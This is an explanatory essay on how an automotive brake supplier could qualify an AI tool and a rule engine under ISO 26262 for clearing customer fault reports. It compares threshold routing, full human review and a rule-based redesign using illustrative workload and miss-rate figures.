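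Some escapes will only be discovered later, perhaps when a second driver describes the fault more clearly. ISO (2018) expects firms to have processes that ensure the "adequate resolution of identified safety anomalies", so the supplier must first resolve the brake fault. It must then find out why the report escaped and which others may have escaped for the same reason.

Suppose a workshop form filled in "display" whenever the mechanic left the component field blank. The log might contain 300 cleared reports from that form. Reading them all would take 30 hours, and the supplier would also have to correct the form. If the supplier only added the one missed report to the AI tool's test set, the other 299 would remain unread.

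### Workload and reliance

| | Threshold routing | Full review | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports read by an engineer | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours at six minutes each | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |
| What the safety case relies on | The AI tool's labels and scores | The engineers' judgement | The rule, the records behind it and the engineers' judgement |
| What can still go wrong | Wrong labels with high scores, and engineers' mistakes on the rest | Tired engineers overlook reports | Wrong component fields, outdated records, faults that cross elements, and engineers' mistakes |

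The redesign's figures leave out the reports that the tool pulls back. The total is about 605 hours when it includes those reports and an audit of 250 cleared reports.

### Testing the redesign

A rule engine with no programming errors still goes wrong if the component field is wrong. Tan makes the same point about any deterministic check that receives wrong values from an earlier step. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 cleared reports have the wrong component, and 20 of these are safety-related. If the tool misses 8 per cent of these 20, the same share it misses of all safety-related reports, it pulls back about 18 and misses about two. It would miss more if the mechanics who choose the wrong component also write the vaguest descriptions.

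Because the safety case cannot rely on the tool here, the supplier needs another check on the field. An audit of 250 cleared reports would find, on average, ten of the 200 wrong fields but only one of the 20 safety-related reports, so the supplier can notice that the form is getting worse long before it could measure a change in the number of escapes.

An outdated traceability table can do more damage than a single wrong label. Suppose developers move the filtering of wheel-speed signals into a module that used to serve only the dashboard, and nobody updates the table. The rule then clears every report about that module. The supplier can prevent this by refusing to clear reports on a release until an engineer has approved its table. If a mistake still gets through, the supplier can correct the table, run the rule again and get an exact list of the affected reports. Correcting a prompt doesn't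 produce such a list, because it may also change the labels of unrelated reports.

AI could also help maintain the table. The Fraunhofer project that idw describes is investigating AI support for analysing the effects of changes and linking safety cases across documents. But if an LLM updated the table without anyone checking the changes, the supplier would again be relying on an AI tool to decide which reports engineers read.

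**A tired reviewer** is still a risk, though the task is somewhat better than reading every report, because about one in ten reports in the queue is safety-related before any come back, compared with one in twenty under full review. The supplier can mix in old reports with known answers to measure how many the engineers miss, and reduce the daily load if that number rises.

Suppose the engineers miss 10 per cent of the safety-related reports they read, and comparing their answers with the tool's labels recovers half of those misses. The redesign would then miss about 27 of the 500 safety-related reports, about 25 through the engineers' errors and two through wrong component fields. Full review would miss 50, or 25 with the comparison. Threshold routing would miss 86, because 40 reports would never reach the engineers and they would miss 46 of the other 460. Adding the comparison would reduce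 that total to 63. With these invented numbers, most of the redesign's remaining misses would come from the people reading the reports.

**A fault that crosses elements** is the hardest case because the rule depends on where the symptom appeared. ZVEI analyses a steering lock that must engage only when the car is stationary. If the software that processes vehicle speed wrongly gives zero, the lock can engage while the car is moving. A driver might first notice the speedometer drop to zero for a second and report a display problem. The brake supplier has to trace "speedometer" back to the speed signal, which its own controller may also use, as well as to the screen.

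According to exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, freedom from interference concerns only cascading failures, not failures with a common cause. A loose power connection, for example, might make the display flicker and later reset the brake controller, although neither element disturbs the other. A report can also be evidence that a protection was just needed, for example if the display restarted because it tried to write into the brake software's memory.

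The supplier should therefore add to the rule that a report qualifies only if the vehicle's log is available and shows no reset, supply fault or memory violation around the time of the event. This would probably bring the number of cleared reports below 5,000, since many customer reports come without a log.

### What the rule engine needs under clause 11

The rule engine is also a software tool, and the supplier relies on it to decide which reports go unread. A malfunction could leave a fault undetected, so the engine is rated TI2. Without a check on its results, it is TD3 and therefore TCL3, the same level as the AI tool under threshold routing.

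This tool is much easier to validate because its specification is complete. The rule has four yes-or-no conditions: the table contains the component and release, the elements carry no safety requirement, the evidence of freedom from interference is current, and the log is clean. These give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations, only one of which clears a report. Testers can run all 16 and then try damaged tables, missing fields and misspelt names.

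The supplier could also aim for TCL1 by having a second, separately written program apply the rule and sending any disagreement to an engineer. In a comparable example from ZVEI, two code generators produce the same code, and comparing the results justifies TD1. ZVEI also notes that removing a redundant tool later can invalidate the classification. The supplier still has to verify the table, because two programs that read the same outdated table will make the same mistake.

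### The cost objection

A manager could object that the redesign takes about 400 more hours a year than threshold routing, roughly a quarter of a full-time post. The real difference may be larger. *Human-Machine Co-Boosted Bug Report Identification with Mutualistic Neural Active Learning* (2026) notes that reports can be vague and very long, which makes them slow to read and easy to misjudge. It also describes manual sorting as impractical once a project attracts enough users.

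But threshold routing takes only 200 hours because nobody checks the other 8,000 reports. Full review is the fairer comparison, and the redesign saves about 395 hours against it. The supplier has to subtract the time for qualifying the rule engine and updating the table, which could use up much of the saving. With 10,000 reports a year, it might reasonably decide to read them all and use the AI tool only for the comparison afterwards.

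At 100,000 reports of the same kind, the redesign would save almost 4,000 hours, while the table would take about as much work to maintain as before. The saving also depends on the vehicle's architecture. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) finds significant challenges in preventing interference on Adaptive AUTOSAR, a software platform for the powerful central computers in newer vehicles. If more functions share one computer and the supplier cannot show that they are separate, fewer reports will qualify.

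### Where a validated gate can still be defended

A statistically validated threshold is still reasonable for work where a mistake causes inconvenience or delay and someone will probably notice it. The supplier could use one to distribute the cleared reports among its quality teams. If a complaint about menu text reaches the wrong team, that team forwards it.

The evidence is also easier to collect. If the supplier can accept up to 5 per cent of these reports going to the wrong team, it needs 59 test reports routed without an error to support that limit at 95 per cent confidence. A limit of 1 per cent would require 299. A test plan that allows for a few errors needs more reports, but quality staff could still label them in a day or two.

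Tan's hypothetical example is closer to safety work. An AI drafts summaries of standardised inspection records, and engineers check a sample against a list of required fields and permitted values. A calibrated gate then accepts the summaries with high scores and sends the rest to an engineer. This could be defensible if later steps use the original records and the summary only helps people find them. If an engineer would approve a brake part from the summary alone, a wrong value could reach the vehicle, and the supplier would need a check on each summary.
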